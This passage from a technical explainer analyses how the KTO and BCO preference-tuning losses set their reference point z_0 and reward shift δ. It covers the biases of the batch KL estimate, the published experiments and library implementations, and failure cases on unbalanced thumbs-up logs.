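The log-ratios add up to 4, so their average is 1 and ẑ_0 = 1. If the actual bread recipe has a thumbs-up and a log-ratio of 4, then at β = 0.1, u is 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3 and the gradient weight is 0.244. If the actual answer about Python has a thumbs-down and a log-ratio of −6, then u is −0.7 and the weight is 0.222. If the first log-ratio in the table had been −5 instead of 3, the average would have been −1, and the clamp would have set ẑ_0 to 0.

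### Where the estimate differs from the KL

Pooling is one source of error. Even if we knew the exact KL on each of the four prompts, their average could be wrong for all of them. A larger batch makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't remove this error, because the estimate converges to the average KL over the dataset rather than to any particular prompt's KL.

The responses also come from the wrong distribution. The KL is an average over what the model would write to this prompt, and the model wouldn't answer a request for a bread recipe with advice about Python. For responses from some other distribution q, the expected log-ratio is

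KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π_θ),

which is positive if training has moved the model toward q and negative if it has moved the model away. So the mismatched pairs measure how training has changed the probability of irrelevant text. A model could change its bread recipes completely while leaving the probability of a Python answer after a bread question as it was. The KL on that prompt would be large and the log-ratio of the mismatched pair would be zero.

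Using relevant responses does not fix the estimate if they come from the wrong model. On the hard prompt above, the exact KL at the optimum is 0.41 nats, but averaging the same log-ratio over the reference policy's responses gives −0.29. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that the KL can also be underestimated because the model may learn to avoid the bad responses in the data regardless of the prompt, which lowers the log-ratios of mismatched pairs.

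The clamp has the opposite effect and biases the estimate upward. A KL divergence can't be negative, so replacing a negative estimate with zero always brings it closer to the true value for that prompt. But this also raises the average. For example, an estimate that is equally likely to be 1 or −1 averages 0 before clamping and 0.5 after. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for lower variance. The clamp raises a negative estimate only to zero, so it would change the −0.29 to 0, which is still below 0.41.

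Small microbatches add noise in addition to these biases. Ethayarajh and colleagues use an effective batch size of 32 and need at least two records per microbatch to form a mismatched pair. If a developer splits 32 records into eight microbatches of four, each update uses eight different values of ẑ_0, and a record's weight depends on which three others share its microbatch.

### The reasons for estimating it this way

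Mismatched pairs require an extra forward pass, whereas the log-ratios of the actual pairs are already available from computing the loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues use mismatched pairs anyway because people often picked the responses in the data as especially good or bad examples. The log-ratios of those responses with their own prompts are therefore unusually large in magnitude and a poor guide to the average.

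The KTO paper also defends the bias in its estimate on psychological grounds. People never see everything a model might write, so their own reference point would be biased too. Because of the availability heuristic, which Kahneman and Tversky also proposed, people would overweight outputs they had recently rated, even ones unrelated to the current prompt.

This defence fits a paid rater who judges many responses in a row better than a thumbs-up log. A microbatch from a log usually mixes records from different users, so someone who clicked thumbs-up on a bread recipe never saw the Python answer in the same microbatch. The argument also concerns how well KTO models human judgment. It gives no reason to expect the estimate to be close to the KL, and Ethayarajh and colleagues don't claim that it is.

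The KTO paper recommends skipping the estimate and setting z_0 = 0 when the reference policy has already been fine-tuned on the same responses that KTO will use as good examples. In that case the estimate quickly approaches zero anyway, because the model has already learned the good responses and spreads the probability it takes from bad ones thinly over many others. According to the paper, the estimate is necessary if the model wasn't fine-tuned first or if the fine-tuning data didn't come from the KTO data.

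### What an error in z_0 changes

Suppose the model has drifted 2 nats from the reference policy on one prompt and 20 nats on another. Response length alone could cause this difference, because a drift of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 20 tokens and 20 nats over 200. Suppose also that the shared estimate is exactly their average, 11 nats.

A response whose log-ratio equals its own prompt's KL should have u = 0 and the maximum weight of 0.25. With the shared estimate, its log-ratio is 9 nats from the reference point on either prompt. At β = 0.1, u is ±0.9 and the weight falls to about 0.21, a small drop. At β = 0.5, u is ±4.5 and the weight falls to 0.011, so a typical response to either prompt has almost no effect on training.

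Responses above and below the average fare differently. The table gives their weights at β = 0.5.

| Log-ratio relative to the prompt's own KL | Exact z_0, either prompt | Shared z_0, 2-nat prompt | Shared z_0, 20-nat prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nats above | 0.045 | 0.149 | 0.0006 |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 6 nats below | 0.045 | 0.0006 | 0.149 |

After some training, responses with a thumbs-up tend to have higher log-ratios than responses with a thumbs-down. On the 2-nat prompt, where the shared z_0 is too high, most of the remaining update comes from the thumbs-up records, so the policy mainly learns to imitate those responses. On the 20-nat prompt, where z_0 is too low, it mainly unlearns the thumbs-down responses. A higher z_0 corresponds to a lower V, so this matches the squared loss, where an offset that is too low pulls the policy toward the data.

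The size of the problem depends on β. For the 2-nat prompt at β = 0.1, the three weights under the shared estimate stay between 0.15 and 0.25. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.1 for most cases and values up to 0.5 when the starting model is already very good. They suggest higher settings for some models, including 0.25 for Llama-3 8B Instruct and 0.5 for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, so a given error in z_0 would matter most for those models. A larger β also shrinks the updates sooner as the model drifts, which may keep the KLs smaller.

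None of this gives the scores a target. If good responses to the hard prompt always earn a thumbs-up and bad ones a thumbs-down, each thumbs-up makes good responses more likely and each thumbs-down makes bad ones less likely. For any fixed z_0, the loss keeps falling until the success rate reaches 100%, while the optimum of the KL-penalized objective has a success rate of 45.1%. In practice, a KTO model stays near its reference policy because updates shrink as scores move away from βz_0 and because training eventually stops.

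When users disagree, the direction of the average update depends on how many of them approve. If a share p gives a response a thumbs-up, the push on that response is proportional to

[λ_D p − λ_U (1 − p)] w(u).

With equal weights, KTO raises a response's probability if more than half of the users approve and lowers it otherwise. In the KL-penalized objective, the threshold is V*(x), which differs from prompt to prompt. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (2026), a paper on training image generators from unpaired scores, calls V*(x) the "oracle baseline". Even an exact z_0 for every prompt would not give KTO this threshold, because z_0 appears only in w(u) and can't move the threshold from one half.

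Because training treats z_0 as fixed, the update contains no term that lowers the KL. This also weakens an intuition that Ethayarajh and colleagues offer for their loss. They argue that if the model raises the score of a good response in some crude way that also raises the KL, u doesn't increase and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what specifically makes the response good. This is true of the loss value, but when the score and βz_0 rise together, u doesn't change, so the weight stays high and training keeps pushing in the same direction.

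### The experiment without z_0

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the reference point by setting it to zero. They started from Zephyr-β-SFT, a model fine-tuned on a different dataset of conversations, and trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. They advise estimating z_0 in this case. The table gives scores on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (difficult reasoning tasks).

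| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with z_0 = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO with the log loss | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Removing z_0 lowered KTO's score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, about as much as keeping only one response per prompt, which discards half the data. KTO without z_0 still beat DPO by a wide margin on both tests. Removing z_0 changed scores on the MMLU knowledge test and the HumanEval coding test by 0.2 points or less. The average over six benchmarks fell from 39.9 to 38.1.

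The last two rows suggest that the shape of the loss matters more than the reference point. With a linear value function, w is constant, so z_0 has no effect on training and no record loses weight. BBH performance collapsed in this case. With the log loss, records that strongly contradict the model keep their full weight, and most of KTO's advantage disappeared.

The experiment compares a shared estimate with zero, so it gives little evidence about how either would compare with a separate KL for each prompt. In the example with KLs of 2 and 20 nats, zero is the better choice for the 2-nat prompt. At β = 0.1, a typical response to that prompt gets a weight of 0.248 with z_0 = 0 and 0.206 with the shared estimate. On the 20-nat prompt, the weight is 0.105 with z_0 = 0 and 0.206 with the shared estimate. A shared estimate can therefore help overall and still be wrong on every prompt. The scores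 also have no error bars, so we shouldn't read much into small differences between rows.

### Rewards that differ only in level

Theorem 4.2 of the KTO paper is the result mentioned earlier: rewards that differ only by a constant on each prompt are equivalent for DPO but can differ in human value, which Ethayarajh and colleagues define as

σ(β(r(x,y) − z_0(x))).

The proof takes one line. Add a constant c > 0 to every reward while keeping z_0(x) the same. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so every value goes up. (If c is negative, every value goes down.)

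The current version of the paper states that the theorem assumes a fixed reference point, and the result depends on this assumption. If z_0(x) were instead the average reward that a person expects from the model on that prompt, adding c to all the rewards would also raise z_0(x) by c, and no value would change.

The theorem shows that comparisons between responses can't determine these values, but it doesn't show that KTO can. KTO's training loss uses log-ratios in place of the theorem's rewards, and adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change a given model's log-ratios. Information about the rewards' overall level can reach KTO only through the labels, for instance if users click thumbs-up more often on prompts where every answer is good.

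Ethayarajh and colleagues tentatively link this theorem to KTO's larger lead over DPO with human judges than with GPT-4. They trained Mistral 7B with each method and compared the models' answers with human-written ones. Human judges preferred the KTO model's answers 72.9% of the time (±5.3 points) and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time (±5.7). With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% (±3.6) and 60.0% (±3.7). KTO's lead was thus 10.8 points with human judges and 5.2 with GPT-4. The intervals are wide enough that the difference between the two leads could be chance, in which case the theorem isn't needed to explain it.

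### What KTO assumes about the normalizer

Researchers describe KTO's treatment of Z(x) in conflicting ways. Richemond and colleagues write that KTO "assumes a constant partition function Z for each prompt of the batch". Matrenok and colleagues write that KTO "simply drops the partition function" and optimizes human utility instead, which makes Z(x) irrelevant. They left KTO out of their experiments partly because they consider it too different from the KL-penalized objective.

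Ethayarajh and colleagues mention Z(x) when they relate scores to rewards. But they derive z_0 from prospect theory, as the reward a person would expect, and never present it as an estimate of the normalizer.

Some algebra settles most of the disagreement. With the exact KL on each prompt, V*(x) cancels at the optimum, as shown above, so KTO needs no assumption about Z(x). With the batch estimate, leaving the clamp aside, each mismatched pair has the score r(x_i,y_j) − V*(x_i) at the optimum. Subtracting their average from the score of an actual response gives

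u = [r(x,y) − r̄] − [V*(x) − V̄*],

where r̄ is the average reward of the mismatched pairs and V̄* is the average prompt constant in the microbatch. Only the average of the prompt constants cancels. The part specific to the prompt remains, and it vanishes for every record only if V* is the same on all the prompts in the microbatch. Richemond and colleagues are therefore right about KTO as people run it, though not about KTO as its paper defines it.

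Matrenok and colleagues point out that KTO's loss doesn't aim to match r = s + V*. The leftover V*(x) − V̄* therefore doesn't give any response a wrong target, but it still affects training through w(u). Appealing to human utility doesn't remove that effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response against the other possible responses to the same prompt, and a number shared across prompts doesn't represent that comparison.

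### Averaging the actual pairs

Diffusion language models write text by filling in masked words in parallel instead of going from left to right. Computing the exact probability of a response is impractical for these models, so *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each log-probability with a lower bound estimated by random masking. Its method, ELBO-KTO, also replaces KTO's reference point with the average estimated log-ratio of the actual prompt-response pairs in the batch, without shifting the responses or applying a clamp. These log-ratios are already available, so averaging them takes essentially no extra computation.

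Ethayarajh and colleagues avoided this average because logged responses tend to be extreme. Jindal and colleagues justify it with a lemma showing that, among all baselines that are the same for every record in a batch, the batch average minimizes the variance that random masking adds to the centered log-ratios. If b is another such baseline and b̂ is the batch average, using b instead of b̂ increases the variance by Var(b − b̂), which can't be negative.

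The lemma doesn't determine whether the baseline is at the right level. Adding a constant to b̂ doesn't change the variance, because Var(b − b̂) is zero for the shifted baseline b. A baseline 10 nats higher would therefore be equally good by this criterion. The lemma also covers only baselines that all the records share. At the optimum, subtracting the average of the actual pairs leaves the same V*(x) − V̄* as subtracting the mismatched estimate.

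The batch average helped considerably in experiments. Jindal and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, on about 13,500 labelled examples and used GPT-4o mini to compare the trained model's answers with those of the original.

| β | Learning rate | Win rate without a baseline | Win rate with the batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.4% | 64.7% |
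| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.5% | 64.8% |

At the same learning rate, the gain from using the baseline was 5.3 points at β = 0.1 and 7.3 at β = 0.2. We'd expect a larger gain at a larger β if the baseline works by keeping scores near the steep part of the logistic function, but two settings can't establish a trend. Like the KTO paper, this experiment compared the baseline with no baseline. It did not test the mismatched estimate or separate baselines for each prompt.

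### How later papers and libraries define z_0

Many later papers define KTO's reference point as shared across prompts. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) adapts KTO to image generators and writes KTO's reference point as the KL averaged over all prompts in the dataset. The paper's method, Diffusion-KTO, applies the loss to single steps of image generation, with a KL for each step. It estimates this KL as KTO does, with a clamped average over unrelated pairs in a batch.

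*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) and *ToolRec* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also define z_0 as the average KL over the training prompts. *ToolRec* used KTO to train the query suggestions in OPPO's phone assistant on click logs. This definition explicitly pools KL across prompts. If each prompt's KL were exact, the batch estimate would approach this average as batches grow.

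Luo and colleagues adjust for differences between users through the weights and keep the same reference point for everyone. A click gets more weight if it comes from someone who rarely clicks, and a missing click gets more weight if it comes from someone who often does.

Other papers define KTO's reference point differently. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) computes the KL on the same prompt, as in the original definition. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the reference point as a batch average over good responses paired with their own prompts, using the mean log-probability per token. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes it as the average score of the other completions in the batch, clipped at zero. These definitions can give very different values. For example, an average over good responses rises as training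 succeeds, even if the average over mismatched pairs does not change. Two papers that report KTO results may therefore use different reference points, and the formula in a paper may not match its code.

The mismatched estimate remains standard in TRL, a widely used open-source training library. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the KTO trainer pairs each prompt with a completion from elsewhere in the batch. It therefore needs more than one record per device and must read the data sequentially so that the mismatched pairs stay the same. The apo_zero_unpaired loss option needs no KL estimate and is exempt from both requirements. In an older version of the documentation, Hugging Face advised using at least four records per step and warned that with fewer, the KL estimate would be poor even if the effective batch were large.

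### A reference point for each prompt

The exact KL is easy to compute when a model has only two possible outputs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) works out KTO for a classifier that answers yes with probability p, with a reference policy that always answers yes half the time. The log-ratio for yes is log 2p, and the KL is p log 2p + (1 − p) log 2(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other gives

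(1 − p) log[p/(1 − p)].

The classifier can compute a separate reference point for each input without a batch, but a language model can't because its KL is a sum over every possible response.

Sampling from the current model would give an unbiased estimate of the KL for each prompt, even with one response, because the expected log-ratio is the KL. But an estimate from one response would be very noisy. *BASIS* reduces similar noise when estimating a prompt's expected reward from one fresh response. It starts with an estimate made before training and refines it with a weighted combination of the rewards on the other prompts in the batch, using different weights for each prompt and leaving out the prompt's own reward. The same method could in principle give KTO a separate z_0(x) for each prompt, but it would have to combine log-ratios instead of rewards. The responses would also have to come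 from the current model, which requires the sampling that the mismatched pairs were meant to avoid.

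## The reward shift in Binary Classifier Optimization

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) is the classification form of the pointwise loss, with −δ as the offset. The language model acts as a classifier that predicts a thumbs-up with probability σ(s(x,y) − δ). The loss on each record is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the user's label.

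If a share p of users approve of a response, the average push on its log-probability is proportional to

p − σ(s(x,y) − δ).

The push is positive while the classifier underestimates approval and is zero when the prediction equals p. Unlike KTO, BCO therefore has a target score, which shifts with δ. If δ is 1 too high, so is the target score.

Jung and colleagues examined how close the cross-entropy loss is to the DPO loss, and chose δ to bring the two closer together rather than deriving it from the normalizer.

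### The bound and its exact gap

Take a good response and a bad response to the same prompt, with scores a and b. The cross-entropy losses on the two records add up to

log(1 + e^(−(a−δ))) + log(1 + e^(b−δ)).

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and multiplying out the product gives

log[1 + e^(−(a−δ)) + e^(b−δ) + e^(−(a−b))].

The shift has cancelled from the last term. The DPO loss on the same pair is log(1 + e^(−(a−b))), which contains only the first and last of the four terms. The other two are positive, so the cross-entropy is always larger than the DPO loss, for any δ. Subtracting one from the other gives the exact gap:

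log(1 + [e^(−(a−δ)) + e^(b−δ)] / [1 + e^(−(a−b))]).

At the start of training, both scores are zero. With δ = 0, the cross-entropy is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. The DPO loss is log 2, or about 0.69, so the gap is also about 0.69.

An earlier version of the BCO paper dropped a logarithm in this proof. The 2025 version keeps all four terms inside the logarithm, and the theorem is unchanged. Jung and colleagues call the numerator, e^(−(a−δ)) + e^(b−δ), the error term and use its size to judge how tight the bound is. This works for choosing δ on a given pair, because the denominator doesn't contain δ, but it works less well for comparing different pairs. For example, if the model ranks a pair the wrong way round, with a = −2, b = 2 and δ = 0, the error term is 14.8, over seven times its starting value, but the gap has fallen to 0.24 because the denominator has grown even more.

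### The best shift for one pair

The two parts of the error term have a fixed product, e^(−(a−b)), whatever δ is. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal (the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means), so the best δ satisfies

δ − a = b − δ, which gives δ = (a + b)/2.

The best shift for a pair is the midpoint of its two scores. If we write t for the distance from δ to that midpoint, the gap simplifies to

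log(1 + cosh(t)/cosh((a−b)/2)).

It is smallest at t = 0 and grows roughly in proportion to the distance once t is large.

With δ at the midpoint, the good response is (a−b)/2 above the shift and the bad one is the same distance below it. Both records then have the same loss, and together they cost

−2 log σ((a−b)/2).

This is twice the DPO loss with β halved. It depends only on the difference between two scores for one prompt, so V*(x) cancels, as in DPO. Computing this midpoint for every prompt would avoid the partition-function problem, but it requires pairs, and a developer who has pairs could use DPO.

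Even here the two losses have different minimizers. If raters prefer the first of two responses 80% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest when the score difference is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The cross-entropy is lowest at a difference of 2.77, because it fits a log-odds of 1.39 to one response and −1.39 to the other. At β = 1, minimizing the DPO loss would multiply the reference policy's probability ratio between the first and second responses by four, and minimizing the cross-entropy would multiply it by sixteen. Jung and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that minimizing an upper bound need not minimize the DPO loss.

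### One shift for the whole dataset

Single-response data have no pairs and so no midpoints. BCO substitutes averages over the two classes of records:

δ = ½ (mean score of all thumbs-up records + mean score of all thumbs-down records).

Each class counts for half, regardless of how many records it has. Scores change during training, so Jung and colleagues track δ with an exponential moving average, which gives recent batches more weight than old ones. They say this makes training more stable.

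The formula extends the result for one pair only by analogy. When all pairs must share a shift, the value that minimizes the average gap is generally not the average of their midpoints. For example, suppose nine pairs have scores of 1 and −1, and a tenth, with very long responses, has scores of −9 and −11. The average midpoint is −1, but the average gap is smallest at about −0.28. An outlier moves the mean in proportion to its distance, but it has less influence on the best shift because the cross-entropy is nearly linear far from δ. The DPO loss doesn't depend on δ, so any change in δ that lowers the cross-entropy narrows the gap by the same amount. The developer could therefore find the better value by treating δ as the classifier's intercept and fitting it by gradient descent.

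That would still be one number for every prompt. Suppose there are two prompts, each with one good and one bad response. On the first prompt, the good response scores 3 and the bad one scores 1. On the second, they score −1 and −3. The good responses average 1 and the bad ones average −1, so δ = 0. But the midpoint between the good and bad scores is 2 on the first prompt and −2 on the second.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
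|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Gap with the prompt's own midpoint | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap with the shared δ | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Push on the good response, own midpoint | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Push on the bad response, own midpoint | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Push on the good response, shared δ | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Push on the bad response, shared δ | −0.73 | −0.05 |

(The push is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score, with its sign reversed.)

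The model separates good from bad equally well on both prompts, and DPO would treat them identically. With the shared shift, training on the first prompt consists almost entirely of unlearning the bad response, and training on the second consists almost entirely of imitating the good one. This is because the classifier is trained to put all good scores above zero and all bad scores below it, wherever the scores on a particular prompt lie.

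### How libraries compute δ

The code people run often departs from the paper's formula. An older edition of Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, the documentation for BCO in the TRL library, describes δ as "the moving average of all implicit rewards". This is a pooled mean, which equals the midpoint of the two class means only when the classes are the same size. If the 10% of records with a thumbs-up have an average reward of 1 and the other 90% average −1, the paper's formula gives 0 and the pooled mean is −0.8.

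The value of δ also depends on the kind of moving average. TRL's general-purpose class for running statistics, in a 2025 copy of Hugging Face's code, keeps a cumulative mean, which weights the first value as much as the latest. If BCO's δ comes from that class, it lags behind the model's current average score. For example, if the average score falls steadily from 0 to −2 over a run, the cumulative mean ends at −1, while an exponential average with a short memory ends close to −2. A δ that is too high corresponds to a V that is too low, so this lag trains the model to imitate the logged responses somewhat, both good and bad.

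*Source code for easydel.trainers.direct_preference_optimization_trainer._fn* (Zare Chavoshi, 2025) is written for paired data and sets δ to the mean score of the current batch instead of a running average. It also lets gradients flow through δ, so adding a constant to every score in a batch leaves the loss unchanged. With one pair per batch, this is exactly the pairwise loss above. With more pairs, only the batch's average level cancels, and differences between prompts remain.

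As of 2026, TRL lists its BCO trainer for unpaired data as experimental. The trainer has a default β of 0.1 and can optionally reweight by prompt. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation includes a paired version of the BCO loss and shows how to combine it with other losses, using the example of Mixed Preference Optimization, a recipe for models that process images and text. The example gives the DPO loss a weight of 0.8, the BCO loss 0.2 and the imitation loss 1.0. A comment in it describes DPO's part as "preference" and BCO's as "quality". But if δ follows the average score, BCO can do little to stop the scores of good and bad responses from falling together, and the imitation loss is better suited to preventing this.

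### Reading δ through the normalizer

Jung and colleagues never present δ as an estimate of the normalizer, but we can infer what it would have to be. The classification form of r = s + V* has the logit s + V*(x), and BCO's logit is s − δ, so the shift that makes the optimal policy a correct classifier is

δ(x) = −V*(x).

To see how this differs from the shift that tightens the bound, suppose the scores in the last example are the rewards, meaning the log-odds that a user approves of the response. Users are lenient on the first prompt and strict on the second. Let β = 1, and suppose the reference policy generates the good and bad responses to each prompt equally often.

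| | Lenient prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the good response | 95% | 27% |
| Approval of the bad response | 73% | 5% |
| Prompt constant V* | 2.43 | −1.57 |
| Correct shift, −V* | −2.43 | 1.57 |
| Optimal score, good response | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimal score, bad response | −1.43 | −1.43 |
| Midpoint of the optimal scores | −0.43 | −0.43 |

The reward difference is 2 on both prompts, so they have the same optimal policy, and the same shift makes the bound tightest. But the shifts that make the classifier correct differ by 4.

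With the shared δ = 0, training aims for scores equal to the raw rewards. The model starts by predicting 50% approval for every response, so training raises the probability of responses that more than half of users like and lowers the rest. The bad response to the lenient prompt becomes more likely, and the good response to the strict prompt becomes less likely. With the correct shifts, the starting predictions would be 92% for the lenient prompt and 17% for the strict one, and all four responses would move in the right direction. Training doesn't correct the mistake later. When the scores reach 3, 1, −1 and −3, every prediction matches the users' approval rate, so the average update is zero, and by symmetry BCO's formula still gives δ = 0. These scores imply total probabilities of 11.4 for the lenient prompt and 0.21 for the strict one, so a policy limited to these two responses per prompt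 could not reach them. Training can get much closer on a sparse log, where most of the probability belongs to responses that nobody rated.

When do the two aims agree? At the optimal policy the scores are r_w − V* and r_l − V*, where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the good and bad responses. Their midpoint is

(r_w + r_l)/2 − V*(x).

This equals −V*(x) only if the two rewards sum to zero, for instance if 80% of users approve of the good response and 20% approve of the bad one. A single δ can serve both aims across a dataset only if V* is the same on every prompt and the average rewards of the two classes sum to zero.

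Balancing the classes helps with the second requirement. Repeating every thumbs-up record k times adds log k to the log-odds of approval for every response. If 0.1% of messages get a heart, repeating each of those records 999 times moves the typical log-odds from −6.9 to 0. But balancing adds the same number on every prompt, so the difference between a lenient prompt and a strict one remains.

Paired data nearly satisfy the conditions by construction. Each pair contributes one positive and one negative label, whether users love both responses or hate both. If raters compare the same two responses repeatedly, the log-odds that they prefer one are the negative of the log-odds that they prefer the other. The strength of the preference can still vary between prompts, but this affects V* much less than variation in the overall level of approval would. A single δ is therefore most likely to work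 on paired datasets.

### The tests on paired data

The published tests are of this favorable kind. The earlier version of the paper compared methods on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, using StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B. The version that Jung and colleagues published at ACL in July 2025 replaces those runs with tests on UltraFeedback and Capybara, a conversation dataset about a quarter the size of UltraFeedback, using four models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B). They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses and then trained it with DPO, KTO, plain cross-entropy (δ = 0) or BCO, using β = 0.1 throughout. GPT-4o judged the models' responses against the preferred responses in the test set, over three random seeds.

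Plain cross-entropy scored higher than the fine-tuned starting model in every case but trailed DPO. Adding the reward shift improved its scores noticeably, and it matched DPO in most configurations. BCO scored higher than DPO for the two larger models on UltraFeedback, though the difference was not statistically significant. KTO usually scored lower than DPO.

Jung and colleagues explain the effect of the shift by how far each model moved from the reference policy. For responses sampled from the reference policy, the average score is

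E_π_ref[s(x,y)] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ),

which is zero at the start and has to become negative if the model is to change. With δ = 0, the loss pushes good scores above zero and bad ones below it, which tends to hold the average near zero. A δ that follows the average down removes this anchor. Their measurements agree: BCO and DPO ended at similar, relatively high KL divergences, and plain cross-entropy stayed closer to the reference policy. So did KTO, whose z_0 fell to zero early in a run on Capybara and, because of the clamp, could go no lower. (The formula applies only roughly to the training data, since the rejected responses are not samples from a model fine-tuned on the preferred ones.)

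On this account, a global level that moves with the model is better than one fixed at zero, and differences between prompts play no part. The account also raises a doubt about the comparison, because all the methods used the same β. If plain cross-entropy did worse mainly because it stayed too close to the reference policy, a smaller β or longer training might have closed part of the gap.

Response length is another possible explanation. The table gives the average number of tokens in the smaller models' responses.

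| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.2-3B, Capybara | Qwen2.5-3B, UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-3B, Capybara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 326 | 387 | 325 | 375 |
| KTO | 298 | 323 | 317 | 345 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 283 | 324 | 310 | 331 |
| BCO | 333 | 417 | 337 | 398 |

BCO produced the longest responses in every column, and Jung and colleagues note that length rose roughly in proportion to performance. They told the judge to ignore length, but such instructions are a weak safeguard against length bias, so some of the gain from the shift could be due to longer responses.

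Another test used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which human raters scored two responses to each prompt for helpfulness. Jung and colleagues turned the top score of 4 into a thumbs-up and every lower score into a thumbs-down. BCO beat DPO with all four models, while KTO beat DPO only with the small ones. The researchers also trained two instruction-tuned models on this dataset and ran standard chat benchmarks, including a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length.

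| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.90 | 26.86 | 31.43 | 47.73 |
| DPO | 25.99 | 29.50 | 30.95 | 47.82 |
| KTO | 23.42 | 27.81 | 28.25 | 47.76 |
| BCO | 28.61 | 31.37 | 30.54 | 50.60 |

The length-corrected result for Llama is the best evidence here that BCO's advantage isn't only due to longer responses. For Qwen, BCO scored slightly below the starting model on the same test. The Arena-Hard scores have confidence intervals of about ±2 points, so BCO's lead over DPO on that benchmark is suggestive at most. The table has no row for plain cross-entropy, so we can't use it to separate the effect of the shift from that of the rest of the method.

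In the comparison with KTO, the two methods may not have been trained on equally balanced data. Only 38.65% of the HelpSteer2 records have a thumbs-up. To correct the imbalance, Jung and colleagues report setting λ_U, KTO's weight on thumbs-down records, to 1.58. Those records are already the majority, so this would raise the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up from 1.6 to 2.5. λ_U may be a misprint for λ_D, the weight on thumbs-up records. If it isn't, KTO trained on more imbalanced data than BCO, for which they oversampled the thumbs-up records. The result also seems to conflict with the KTO paper's finding that KTO lost most of its advantage on math and reasoning when it used the log loss. BCO uses the same log loss with a different offset, and it did better than KTO on chat. Noisy labels and the choice of benchmark could explain the disagreement, but neither paper tests them together.

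HelpSteer2 is somewhat closer to a thumbs-up log, because its labels depend on absolute scores. But Jung and colleagues kept only prompts whose two responses had different scores, so no prompt could have two thumbs-up. The 7,221 prompts have about 5,580 thumbs-up in total, so 77% of prompts have one label of each kind and the rest have two thumbs-down. Each prompt's approval rate is therefore either zero or one half, and these runs barely test the case in which −V*(x) and a shared δ are furthest apart.

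## When good and bad labels come from different prompts

Most BCO tests use paired datasets, in which each prompt has one good response and one bad one, so the prompt gives almost no information about the label. In user feedback, the prompt can help predict the label. The earlier version of Jung and colleagues' paper gives the example of a deployed model that writes well and codes poorly. Most of its thumbs-up records would be about writing and most of its thumbs-down records about coding.

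This case is hard to handle with any shared offset. The prompt constant V*(x) is high on prompts where users like most of what the model writes and low on prompts where they like little of it. The label is therefore correlated with the term that the loss leaves out. This causes omitted-variable bias, in which training treats differences between prompts as differences between responses.

### Lowering the loss without telling good from bad

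Here is an invented log of 200 records.

| Prompt type | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 80 | 20 |
| Coding | 20 | 80 |

Suppose users' clicks are random, with an 80% chance of approval for any writing response and a 20% chance for any coding response. No response is then better than another to the same prompt, so the correct scores are all zero and training should not change the policy. With the correct constants, 1.39 for writing and −1.39 for coding, the classification loss would not change it.

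With BCO's shared shift δ, the classifier initially predicts 50% approval for every record, at a loss of 0.693 per record. If training raises the scores of all logged writing responses to 1.39 and lowers those of all coding responses to −1.39, the loss falls to 0.500, while δ stays at zero by symmetry. To get the same loss by separating good responses from bad ones, the model would have to score every approved response at 0.43 and every rejected one at −0.43.

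Training can reach these scores because the logged responses hold almost none of the probability. At β = 0.1, a score of 1.39 means a response is about a million times as likely as before. Over 500 tokens, that takes an average increase of less than 3% in each token's probability. Training makes the logged writing answers more likely, including the 20 that users disliked, and the logged coding answers less likely, including the 20 that users liked.

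KTO has the same weakness. With z_0 = 0, its loss on this log starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.32 when the scores reach ±1.39. BCO's loss is lowest at those scores because its predictions match the approval rates, but KTO's loss keeps falling toward 0.2 as the scores for the two types move further apart.

### BCO's reweighting

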